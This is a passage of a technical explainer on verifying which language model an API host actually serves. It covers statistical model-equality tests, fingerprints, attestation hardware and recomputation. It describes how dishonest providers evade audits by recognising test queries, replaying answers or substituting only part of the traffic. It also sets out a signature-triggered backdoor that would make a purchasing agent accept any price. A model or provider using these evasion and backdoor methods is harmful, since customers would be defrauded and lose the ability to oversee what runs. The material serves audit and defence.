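Here y and y′ are independent answers from P, z and z′ are independent answers from Q, and E is the average. The first two terms measure how much each model's answers resemble other answers from the same model, and the third measures how much one model's answers resemble the other's. If P and Q are equal, the terms cancel. Gao and colleagues got good results with a simple k based on the Hamming distance, which compares two answers to the same prompt position by position.

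The earlier case of two models that accept an offer with probabilities 0.90 and 0.84 gives a small example. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. Two answers from the promised model match with probability 0.82, two from the replacement with probability 0.7312, and one from each with probability 0.772. The result is

MMD² = 0.82 + 0.7312 − 2 × 0.772 = 0.0072.

Even two samples from the same model will show some gap, so the verifier has to know how large a gap chance can produce. A permutation test estimates this without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. The pump maker pools both samples, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes MMD², repeating this 1,000 times. If 12 of the random splits produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 1.3 per cent, and the pump maker rejects H₀ at the 5 per cent level.

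In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against changes such as quantisation, watermarking and fine-tuning, using about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, or some 200 to 250 requests. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 of them served a different distribution from Meta's published weights. Some of these deviated further from the weights than an entirely different model would have. Both the models and the services have since changed, but the audit showed that a customer can find real deviations with a few hundred requests. The audit could not show whether a host had quantised the model to save money or had a software fault.

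### Quantised copies and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests, for example by substituting a model very similar to the promised one. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantised version, but the classifiers were right only about 50 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

Detection is still possible, because a test can combine many answers that are individually almost uninformative. Suppose a classifier is right 52 per cent of the time, so that it labels 48 per cent of the genuine model's answers as quantised and 52 per cent of the quantised model's. To distinguish these rates with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, the pump maker would need about 1,700 answers. That is feasible, but far more than the eight queries LLMmap uses.

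Another method of evasion is to replace only some of the answers. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the MMD test lost power when the substitute supplied only 20 per cent of the answers. The formula explains the loss. As with total variation distance, sending only a share s of the requests to the replacement shrinks every difference by the factor s, but MMD² contains the square of these differences:

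MMD²(P, (1 − s)P + sQ) = s² · MMD²(P, Q).

With s = 0.2, only 4 per cent of the signal remains. In the example above, MMD² falls from 0.0072 to about 0.0003.

How badly this hurts a verifier depends on whether a single answer can expose the replacement. Suppose first that it can, for instance because the replacement always fails a question that the promised model always gets right. The only way to miss the substitution is for all N queries to reach the promised model, which happens with probability

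(1 − s)^N.

Now suppose that single answers prove nothing and the verifier can only measure an average score. The replacement's average differs by δ from that of the promised model, so the mixture's average differs by sδ. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores and the verifier knows the promised model's average, it needs about

N ≈ 10.8 · σ² / (s²δ²)

answers for a 5 per cent risk of error either way. The table gives the two sample sizes for a replacement whose average score differs by one standard deviation, with a 95 per cent chance of detection.

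| Share substituted | Queries if one answer exposes the replacement | Queries if only the average shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 1 | 11 |
| 20 per cent | 14 | about 270 |
| 10 per cent | 29 | about 1,080 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | about 4,300 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | about 108,000 |

Halving the share roughly doubles the number of queries in the first column and quadruples it in the second. The classifier that is right 52 per cent of the time needs about 42,000 answers instead of 1,700 if the reseller quantises only one answer in five. A verifier who expects partial substitution should therefore look for individual answers that the promised model would hardly ever give.

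Some services return the log probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. These numbers contain much more information than the text. If two machines computed them identically, the pump maker could detect a swap from a single answer by comparing the values with those from its own copy of the model. Cai and colleagues judged this method favourably in April 2025 but were more sceptical in their September revision, because ordinary numerical differences between servers also change the values. Many services do not return log probabilities, and a dishonest one could make them up.

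### Ranking one answer per prompt

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt about ten times, which a provider might notice. The rank-based uniformity test (RUT) by Zhu and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary user requests. But it requires more computation on the reference model, and the verifier must run its own copy of that model.

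For each prompt, the verifier gets one answer from the service and m answers from its own copy of the reference model, then scores them all. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and found that log-rank separated the models best. For each token in an answer, the verifier ranks all possible next tokens by the probability the reference model gives them and takes the natural logarithm of the actual token's rank. The score is the average of these logarithms over the answer. The logarithm is 0 for the reference model's first choice and 2.3 for its tenth.

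The test then asks where the service's answer falls among the m reference answers:

r = (number with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / m,

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 93 of 100 reference answers score lower and two score the same, r lies between 0.93 and 0.95. When the service runs the promised model, its answer is just one more draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The answers of a different model tend to cluster in some part of this range.

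To detect such clusters, the verifier sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²,

where r_(i) is the i-th lowest rank. The statistic measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. For an honest service, it averages about 0.17 and exceeds 0.46 in 5 per cent of tests.

Suppose a replacement's answers score higher than the promised model's, so that the probability of a rank below u is u² instead of u. With 100 prompts, ω² averages about 3.5 if the replacement gives every answer, and the test will almost certainly detect the substitution. If the replacement gives only 20 per cent of the answers, ω² averages about 0.30, and the test will usually miss the substitution. RUT therefore also needs larger samples to detect partial substitution.

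Zhu and colleagues compared RUT with the MMD test and another standard statistical test, allowing each the same number of requests to the service. RUT had higher power in every case they tested, including quantisation, fine-tuning, hidden system prompts that disable safety rules, and complete replacement. For five models on commercial services, its results largely agreed with those of the other tests. In all of these comparisons, the reference copy was assumed to have the same decoding settings as the promised service, which is often untrue with a commercial host.

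### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

The test in *API-TAIL* addresses that problem. If a host raises the temperature, all its answers become somewhat less likely under the reference model. If it secretly sends one request in ten to another model, most answers look normal and a few are very unlikely. The test removes the shift that affects all answers and then counts the very unlikely ones.

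The verifier runs the promised model on each returned answer and records the probability of every token at a temperature T. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. Let s_t be the surprisal of token t, H_t its expected value under the model, and σ_t² its variance. The score of an answer is

z(T) = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²).

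Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and each token's surprisal has an expected value of 0.5 and a variance of 1. If two tokens each had a probability of one in a thousand and the rest were as surprising as expected, z would rise to about 2.3. With three such tokens, it would rise to about 3.5.

API-TAIL next tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the z-scores of the whole batch add up as nearly as possible to zero. It then counts the answers that still have a score above 3:

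K = number of answers with z > 3.

To set the threshold K, the verifier generates answers with its own copy of the model under each of 16 to 19 permitted configurations. For each configuration, it finds a value of K that honest batches exceed at most 5 per cent of the time, and it uses the largest of these values. If scores were normally distributed, only about one honest answer in 740 would score above 3. But the thresholds for batches of 200 answers were between 5 and 8, so honest configurations produce many more answers scoring above 3 than a normal distribution would produce.

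The researchers at TokenRhythm tested this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. They mixed real answers from six substitute models into answers from the promised one. The table gives the test's power when 10 per cent of 200 answers came from the substitute.

| Promised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
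|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
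| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Models from another family were easy to detect, and the previous release of the same model was the hardest. For short answers from the outside host's Qwen3.6-27B, doubling the sample to 400 raised the power from 0.33 to 0.62. The most worrying result, in the second row, is that the test almost never detected long answers from the developer's own version of Qwen3.6-27B. Its power stayed at or below 0.07 even with 400 answers and a quarter of them substituted, although the outside host's version of the same model was detectable. A reseller that knew about the test could try several sources of the older model and choose the one that passes.

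The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of the 26 ordinary hosts, and below 1 per cent for most of them. These low rates depended on knowing hosts' behaviour well. When the researchers left out configurations that penalise repetition, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27 per cent of short-answer audits. One host ran the promised model but openly added its own system prompt, and it failed 79 per cent of short-answer audits and 99 per cent of long-answer audits. Hosts with 4-bit weights nearly always passed short-answer audits, which agrees with the coin-toss result for quantised models.

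The requests for one audit cost less than $0.16, and the computing took between two and eight minutes on one graphics card. Both would be acceptable to the pump maker if it can run a model of 27 or 31 billion parameters.

TokenRhythm also reports that RUT and the MMD test had zero power against 10 per cent substitution in the same trials. This need not contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compared the service with a reference in one fixed configuration. TokenRhythm raised every test's thresholds until the test tolerated all permitted configurations. Because RUT does not correct for temperature changes, it then had to tolerate very large shifts. TokenRhythm is also a preprint presenting its own method, and it used its own adapted versions of the rival tests. Its results are good evidence that honest differences between hosts can ruin a test, but weaker evidence that API-TAIL is the best remedy.

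### A cheap test for closed models

RUT and API-TAIL both need the reference model's token probabilities, which the pump maker cannot compute for a closed model. Distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA), a method from Miao and colleagues, needs only text from the reseller and the official service. The tester repeatedly asks a model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Language models are poor at choosing randomly, and each tends to favour particular options, so the frequencies of its choices serve as a fingerprint.

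For each question j, DFA compares the reseller's frequencies with the official ones and computes a p-value p_j. It then combines the J p-values with a formula called the Cauchy combination test. With equal weights, this is

T = (1/J) Σ tan((0.5 − p_j)π), p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π.

The tangent grows very quickly as p_j approaches zero, so a strong difference on one question can decide the result. The p-values 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have an ordinary average of 0.44, but their combined p-value is about 0.005, so the verifier rejects H₀ even though four of the five questions showed no significant difference.

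Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of a promised model and a replacement. They report high detection rates at the 5 per cent significance level with five questions and 250 requests to the reseller. For the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, assuming the verifier had already stored the official frequencies.

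The method can also estimate which model the reseller is using and how often. If the verifier has the frequencies P_k of several candidate replacements, it looks for the candidate k and the share s that make the observed choices most likely under

(1 − s)P + sP_k.

In simulations based on stored answers, these estimates became more precise with more requests. The estimates assume that the reseller sends the same share of every kind of request to the replacement, which a reseller watching for audits would not do.

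A rejection does not prove substitution here either. Miao and colleagues found that even minor changes to the settings could cause a rejection for some models. They also state that queries alone cannot distinguish a different model from a hidden instruction, an added tool or some other change in the service.

### Providers that recognise the questions

All these calculations assume that the service treats test questions like any others. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider can break this assumption by keeping a list of known test questions. It sends those questions to the promised model, or returns answers saved from it, and uses a cheaper model for everything else, so the verifier doesn't test the model that ordinary users get.

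If the provider recognises a fraction r of the test questions and answers those with the genuine model, the share of substituted answers in the test falls from s to s(1 − r). For a test that measures an average, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r)². A provider that recognises nine questions in ten therefore makes the required sample a hundred times larger, and no sample is large enough to detect substitution by a provider that recognises all of them.

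The tests differ greatly in how easily a provider could recognise them.

| Test | Access to the promised model | Typical requests to the service | How the requests look |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Recorded answers from known models | 8 | Fixed, published, partly malformed |
| Model Equality Testing | A sample of its answers | 200 to 250 | The same prompts about ten times each |
| RUT | A local copy | One per prompt | Ordinary user requests |
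| API-TAIL | A local copy | 200 | Ordinary user requests |
| DFA | The official service | 250 | Five simple choices, repeated many times |

DFA costs little to run, but its queries are easy to recognise because hardly any genuine customer asks for a random colour fifty times. A dishonest reseller could pass without the promised model by storing the official frequencies, recognising the question and drawing an answer from them at random. *API-TAIL* notes that other researchers have already shown that a service can spoof fingerprints.

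With an open-weight model, the pump maker can test the answers its agent receives in normal work instead of asking special questions. The reseller then cannot use the promised model only for the audit, because any e-mail might be part of it. At 30 exchanges a day, the agent would produce the 200 answers for API-TAIL in about seven working days. The verifier has to score each answer with the full input that produced it, including the system prompt and the history, so the test requires access to the harness, which a supplier would not have.

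The result would also arrive after the agent had sent the e-mails. Because it would cover a whole week, a reseller that swapped the model only on Wednesday afternoon would look like one that had swapped a small share of the answers all week, and would be just as hard to catch.

### Secrets planted in the model

Before releasing a model, a developer can make it easier to identify by fine-tuning it to give a particular, improbable answer to a particular, improbable prompt. For example, a meaningless string of 12 words might produce the name of a certain river. Anyone who knows the pair can send the prompt and check whether the model names the river. An unrelated model will almost never do so, so one wrong answer reveals the replacement, and the small numbers in the first column of the earlier table apply. If a substitute answers 10 per cent of requests, 29 such prompts give a 95 per cent chance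 of detecting it.

The main obstacle is that the verifier depends on the developer. Miao and colleagues point out that an outside auditor cannot add a fingerprint to a model already in service. The pump maker would have to persuade the developer to plant pairs and share some of them in confidence.

The secret also can't show that the service runs the promised version of the model. Developers usually plant fingerprints to show that somebody has copied their model, so they design them to survive fine-tuning and other changes. A quantised or retrained copy would probably still name the river, so the pump maker would know only that the service runs the promised model or a descendant of it.

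Each pair can also be used only once with a given provider. When the pump maker sends the string of 12 words, the provider can save both the prompt and the answer. A simple program can then return the river whenever the string arrives, whatever model handles the other requests. This is a replay, and a nonce cannot prevent it, because the model has learned a fixed answer to a fixed prompt.

Each check therefore uses up some of the verifier's secret pairs. With 1,000 pairs and ten per check, it can make 100 checks, or one a day for just over three months. Two customers who share a list have to keep track of which pairs each provider has already seen. If resellers exchange their records, a pair used with one is no longer safe to use with any of them.

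An unused pair can also fail. A provider that doesn't know the secret can still notice that a string of 12 unrelated words is an unusual prompt. It could forward every unusual prompt to the promised model, relay the answer, and use the cheap model for normal requests. The developer could choose a more natural prompt, but then an ordinary user might send it by accident and get the name of a river in reply.

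### Backdoors that queries cannot find

An attacker can also use a planted secret against the verifier. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical series of queries to the model will reveal. A backdoor here is a hidden rule that makes the model behave differently on inputs that only the attacker can produce.

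Their first construction uses a digital signature. Let f be the original model, g the behaviour that the attacker wants, and v a public key for which the attacker holds the private key. The changed model treats part of each input x as a message m and another part as a signature t:

f̃(x) = g(x) if t is a valid signature of m under v, and f̃(x) = f(x) otherwise.

The two models give the same answer on any input without a valid signature, so to see a difference, the verifier would have to forge a signature without the private key. If forging takes about 2^128 attempts, a computer that makes a billion billion attempts per second would need about ten trillion years. Even a verifier with its own copy of f to compare with cannot find an input on which the models differ.

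The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, and that the verifier has limited computing power and can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who could read the program would see the signature check at once. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than language models, but their construction carries over fairly directly to a text service. An e-mail has room for a signature, which could look like a long reference number, and the provider could put the check in ordinary code in front of the model without changing the weights.

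In the pump maker's case, a dishonest reseller might make the agent accept any price in an e-mail whose reference number contains a valid signature, and then sell such numbers to a supplier. The MMD test, RUT, API-TAIL and DFA would receive the same answers as from an honest service, so they would flag the reseller no more often than an honest one, apart from a negligible chance of hitting a valid signature by luck. The same is true of any future test that uses only queries, as long as the signatures can't be forged.

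A second construction hides the backdoor even from a verifier who has the complete network and its training data. It requires a further assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. The proof covers only particular simple kinds of network, such as those trained with random Fourier features, and does not extend to today's large language models. A verifier who has the hash of a clean version could still detect the change, because planting the backdoor alters the weights.

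The theorem is of little use to a reseller who wants to save money, because the changed model has to run f on every ordinary request and so costs at least as much as the original. A cheaper model will normally answer some ordinary requests differently, and a verifier who can sample those requests unnoticed can detect the difference with enough answers. Queries can therefore expose a cheaper replacement in everyday use, but they can't rule out a hidden exception added at extra cost.

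Once the attacker uses the backdoor, the pump maker has the evidence in its mailbox. The two models respond differently to the e-mail with the signed reference number, so the pump maker can run that e-mail on its own copy of the promised model and compare the answers. But it would still have to find the e-mail among thousands, and the agent would already have accepted the price.

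## Attestation and recomputation as evidence of what ran

A host may behave well only when it expects a test, so the pump maker could ask for evidence about the computation itself instead of questioning the service. Attestation supplies a signed, hardware-backed report of what software and data a machine has loaded, so the pump maker trusts a chip manufacturer instead of the hosting firm. Recomputation means running the promised model again on recorded inputs to see whether it could have produced the recorded outputs, which requires the pump maker to trust its own copy of the model.

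### Measuring what a machine loads

Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip with registers that no program can set to a value of its choice. A program can only extend a register with a measurement, which is the hash of a component:

new = H(old ‖ measurement).

The register starts at zero when someone switches the server on. The first code to run, which comes with the hardware, measures the boot program, extends the register and only then starts the boot program. The boot program does the same with the operating system, the operating system with the program that runs the model, and that program with the file of weights. If m₁ to m₄ are the four measurements, the register ends up holding

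r = H(H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃) ‖ m₄).

If the hosting firm alters the program that runs the model, the operating system measures the altered file before starting it, so the register already differs from its expected value when the program begins to run. The program can extend the register again, but to restore the expected value it would need a measurement that hashes to that value, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

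To get a report, the pump maker sends the server a nonce. The TPM signs the register and the nonce with a key that never leaves the chip. The pump maker then checks that the manufacturer has certified the key, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that r equals an approved value.

If the software is open source and the model is open-weight, the pump maker can compute the approved value from the published files, but only the provider can compute it for a closed model. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash, so customers can at least see whether the provider keeps serving the same file.

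The register also covers only what someone chose to measure. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that some deployments don't measure the model file. If a server's measurements stop at the operating system, the host can load any model and still produce a genuine report.

A TPM records a program's contents when it starts but does not protect the program from the server's operator afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) adds that protection. The processor isolates one program or one virtual machine, encrypts its memory and blocks the operator from reading or altering it. It also measures the contents at launch and signs reports on them, much as a TPM does.

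### Tying an answer to the report

A report on a machine contains nothing about any particular e-mail. The hosting firm could show the pump maker a perfect report and have a different server write to the bearing supplier. To connect the two, the machine can include the hash of the answer a in the data it signs, along with the register and the nonce N:

s = Sign(r ‖ H(a) ‖ N).

Sokolov tried this in a small experiment. He built a signed record of an agent's action, hashed its outcome, and had a TPM sign the hash with a fresh nonce and four registers, one of which stood for the model. He then presented the evidence in four ways:

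| Evidence presented | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state, fresh nonce | Accepted |
| A different digest in the model's register | Valid signature, but the register differs from the approved value |
| The first report again, under a new nonce | Rejected as stale |
| A forged outcome with the first report | Rejected |

The experiment shows that the steps work together, but it provides little evidence about security in practice. The TPM was a software emulator, the record of the action was synthetic, and an arbitrary digest replaced a hash of real weights. Sokolov describes the result as a demonstration of feasibility and makes no claim about real hardware.

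A real TPM alone would also leave a gap, because the chip signs whatever hash the software gives it. A program with access to the signing key could have a cheaper model write the answer and then ask the TPM to sign that answer's hash. The verifier therefore has to know that the measured software submits only the promised model's outputs and that no other program can use the key. A TEE makes this easier, because only code inside it can fill in the signed field, and the measurement covers that code. Someone still has to read the code to check that it does what it should.

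If binding works, the pump maker no longer needs statistics to detect partial substitution. A host that sends one e-mail in ten to a cheaper model has no valid report for those e-mails, so the first e-mail without one reveals the substitution.

### Attestation for agents

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, apply output binding to complete runs of an agent. Their system is a test environment in which regulators could check an agent's behaviour without seeing the model's weights. The agent's control program runs in Intel TDX, a TEE for whole virtual machines, and the model runs on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip with its own TEE. For every call to the model, KNOX signs

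H(w, x, y),

where w stands for the weights, x for the complete input and y for the output. It adds the graphics chip's own report. A regulator who knows the hash of the approved weights can conclude that they produced y from x. Including x would also help the pump maker, because it would reveal a system prompt that a reseller had added.

Asking the hardware to sign every step would be slow, so KNOX enters the steps in a hash chain, which works like the TPM register:

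c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ i ‖ m_i).

The hardware signs the last value of the chain once per run, along with a hash of the run's structure. Removing, reordering or changing any step would alter these values. In tests with three open-weight models, producing the evidence and running the checks took 18 to 53 milliseconds, while the runs lasted from about 3 seconds to almost 4 minutes. This added less than 1 per cent to the run time in every test, not counting the slowdown from the TEEs.

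KNOX's signatures, as defined, include no nonce from the verifier, so a company could present an old run as a new one. KNOX does hash the prompt, so the regulator can prevent this by putting a nonce there. The experiments measured speed and how well KNOX blocked forbidden actions, but Duddu and colleagues rely on the design of the signatures for their claim that KNOX resists swapped weights.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies attestation to a narrower claim. A developer wants to keep an agent secret but prove that a public guardrail, a program that filters unsafe content, has checked its replies. The TEE measures a public program containing the guardrail, and this program then loads the private agent. The signed report covers the user's message and the reply. In simulated attacks, verification detected a changed line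 in the guardrail in all 10 trials, a changed byte in the report in all 100 trials, and a changed reply in all 100 trials.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating this as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they used, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content in their test. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and look for wording that gets past it. The TEE does not measure the private agent, which could exploit a flaw in the surrounding program to bypass the guardrail.

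The system also called its language models through outside APIs. The attestation report can show which address the program contacted, but not which model replied. If the pump maker attested its purchasing agent this way, a supplier could check the harness, but the reseller could still swap the model.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) checks the model without relying on hardware. Before an agent acts, ATI compares its model, one of its tools and its system prompt with approved versions. Nguyen and Husain tested this in simulated organisations whose agents send each other requests. When they secretly replaced the model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the check raised the share of attacks stopped from 0 to 100 per cent. For altered system prompts, the share rose from 27 to 100 per cent.

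These results do not apply when the host is dishonest. The simulated check is an unsigned comparison in the same process as the agent it protects, so an attacker who controls that process could alter both the check and the model. It also runs only once, when a request first enters the network. The software that Nguyen and Husain released differs from the simulation and requires the calling agent's host to sign a report. They acknowledge that it cannot detect a false report from a compromised host. If the pump maker suspected the reseller, as host, of substitution, it would be relying on the reseller's own report.

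| System | Who signs | Covers the model | Covers the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokolov's experiment | Emulated TPM | Only by a stand-in digest | Yes |
| KNOX | Intel and Nvidia hardware | Yes, by a hash of the weights | Yes |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves | No | Yes |
| ATI simulation | Nobody | Yes, by an unsigned comparison | No |

### What a trusted execution environment costs

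Cai and colleagues measured how much a TEE slows a model down by running Llama-3-8B on one H100 with and without the TEE. With a single request, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15.38 per cent. With 64 simultaneous requests, it fell from 971 to 943, or 2.88 per cent. The first token also took longer to arrive, by 9 per cent with one request and 16 per cent with 64. A busy host that charges by the token would care most about the 2.88 per cent loss, which is too small to be a good reason for refusing attestation.

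Running the rest of the agent in a TEE can add relatively more delay and expense. In tests by Jin and colleagues on Amazon's cloud, the guardrails and the agent's replies took 25 to 38 per cent longer than without a TEE, mainly because of encryption and the extra network steps. Signing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The TEE had to hold the whole guardrail program and its operating system in memory, which required a larger machine at 19.2 US cents an hour (about 138 dollars a month) instead of about one cent an hour (7.50 dollars a month). A company that places orders of up to 20,000 euros could easily afford this, but a hobbyist might not be able to.

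### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A valid report with a fresh nonce proves that some genuine machine is in the approved state, but not that the same machine is answering. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008), Bryan Parno described what he called a cuckoo attack, which exploits this gap. Malicious software on the user's computer forwards the user's challenge to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and has a genuine, working TPM. The user receives a valid report and trusts the infected computer.

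A hosting firm could do the same with one honest server and a hundred cheap ones. A cheap server would forward the pump maker's nonce to the honest server, pass back the report, and then write the e-mails with a smaller model. The nonce does not help against this kind of relay.

Output binding defeats this version of the attack. If each report covers the answer, the cheap server must also get the answer from the honest one, so the pump maker receives what it paid for. Cai and colleagues describe another defence, in which the program inside the TEE generates its own key pair and the report includes the public key. The customer can then set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, and the cheap servers can only pass on traffic they cannot read.

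Neither defence shows where the attested machine is. Parno's proposals relied on a physical link between the user and the chip, such as a special socket or an identity code on the computer's case. That could work for a computer on a desk, but not for a rented server in another country, so the pump maker would not know who has physical access to the machine. Current TEEs depend on that person being honest.

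### Physical attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, where it can observe or redirect data. The TEE encrypts its memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that the hardware uses to sign attestation reports.

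Someone with such a key can sign a report for any register value, nonce and answer on an ordinary computer with no TEE, and the report would pass all the pump maker's checks. The manufacturer could revoke the stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not meant to withstand attackers with physical access. This limit is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers or other customers. It is much less reassuring when the suspect owns the server, since a small reseller that keeps its machines in a rented room, for example, can open them whenever it likes.

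Software updates alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because the weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from what KNOX is supposed to resist. They wrote in 2026 that KNOX's guarantees would cover these attacks once manufacturers implement defences. Until then, an attestation is only as reliable as the physical security of the building that houses the processor, and the attestation report contains no evidence about that security.

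### Running the model again

Recomputation can provide evidence of what ran without relying on the host's hardware. The pump maker's harness records every input it sends and every answer it receives. If the model is open-weight, the pump maker can run its own copy on the same inputs and compare the answers.

The simplest recomputation check would require an identical answer, but honest servers would often fail it because of rounding differences. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips keep more digits, but the order of their additions varies with the hardware and the load.

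*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the same input to one large model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software was set to always choose the most probable token. He also showed that special software can remove these differences on fixed hardware, which would allow an exact comparison. But competing hosts use different chips and programs, so a customer who wants to compare them has to accept small deviations.

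The verifier can feed the host's complete answer into its own copy of the model, so that one deviation doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. At each position, the model computes the token it would have generated next, given the host's text up to that point. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model processes all the tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual speedup at three to five times.

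### Comparing internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares values from inside the model. Before a model assigns probabilities to the next token, it produces a list of several thousand values, called its last hidden state. Every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest values and sends them with the text. The verifier recomputes them and accepts the answer if its values are close enough to the host's.

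Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. In a test with 2,000 prompts, they compared the exponent of each number, which gives its rough size. The exponents matched exactly for 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5 per cent of all 4,096 values. For the usual 16-bit format, TOPLOC allows up to 38 mismatched exponents out of 128 and also limits the differences in the remaining digits.

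To save space, the host sends the 128 values as the coefficients of a polynomial, from which the verifier can calculate the value at each position. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 for the full hidden states. In tests on three models and several types of graphics chip, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that TOPLOC misses small deviations such as quantisation because it uses a single tolerance for all models. The two findings may be compatible, because a change of precision can mean anything from a different 16-bit format to 4-bit weights. Their finding matters to the pump maker, whose reseller might use a 4-bit copy.

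The second objection applies to any method that checks only internal values. A host can have a cheap model write the e-mail, then run the promised model over the finished text once and send the resulting values. These will match because the promised model did process that text, so a match doesn't show that it wrote the e-mail. The host would still save money, since reading text is several times faster than writing it.

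### Sharing the random numbers

*DiFR* deals with this by checking the choice of each token. A computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts with a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the pump maker and the host agree on a seed, the pump maker can predict the host's "random" choices.

Many programs that run language models choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's raw score and taking the highest total:

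z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i,

where ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g_i is noise calculated from the seed. The verifier computes the same totals and measures how far the host's token t* falls behind its own first choice t̂:

δ = z(t̂) − z(t*).

If the host and the verifier chose the same token, δ is zero. Suppose the next word in an e-mail is a delivery day, and the verifier calculates totals of 5.20 for Tuesday, 5.18 for Wednesday and 3.60 for Friday. If the host wrote "Wednesday", δ is only 0.02, which a rounding difference could easily explain. A δ of 1.60, for "Friday", is much harder to explain. The verifier caps very large values, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the result with a threshold set from tests on honest configurations.

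In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When a host used 4-bit weights, 300 tokens, roughly the length of one e-mail, were enough to distinguish it from an honest host almost perfectly. Partial substitution is much harder to hide when a 4-bit copy can be detected from so little text.

The comparison became less precise when the host and the verifier used different graphics chips. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method still detected every fault that Karvonen and colleagues introduced, but it needed up to a few thousand tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the normal differences between honest runs on two types of chip partly hid a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. Larger changes, such as switching to 4-bit weights, remained easy to detect.

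The sample can be smaller still if the host sends extra data. A variant of *DiFR* that has the host send a compressed version of the model's internal values detected 4-bit weights from just two tokens. This variant cannot check how the host chose the tokens, so it has the same weakness as TOPLOC against text from a cheap model.

For ordinary text, the host has to use the agreed seed and the same method of choosing tokens. Without that agreement, the pump maker can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. A dishonest host could handle temperature-zero requests more carefully than others, so the test works best if the agent always uses that setting.

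Customers of a closed model cannot use this method themselves because they have no copy to run. The provider could use it internally to look for faults such as those that affected Claude in 2025, and an auditor with access to the weights could do so on customers' behalf.

### How many answers to check

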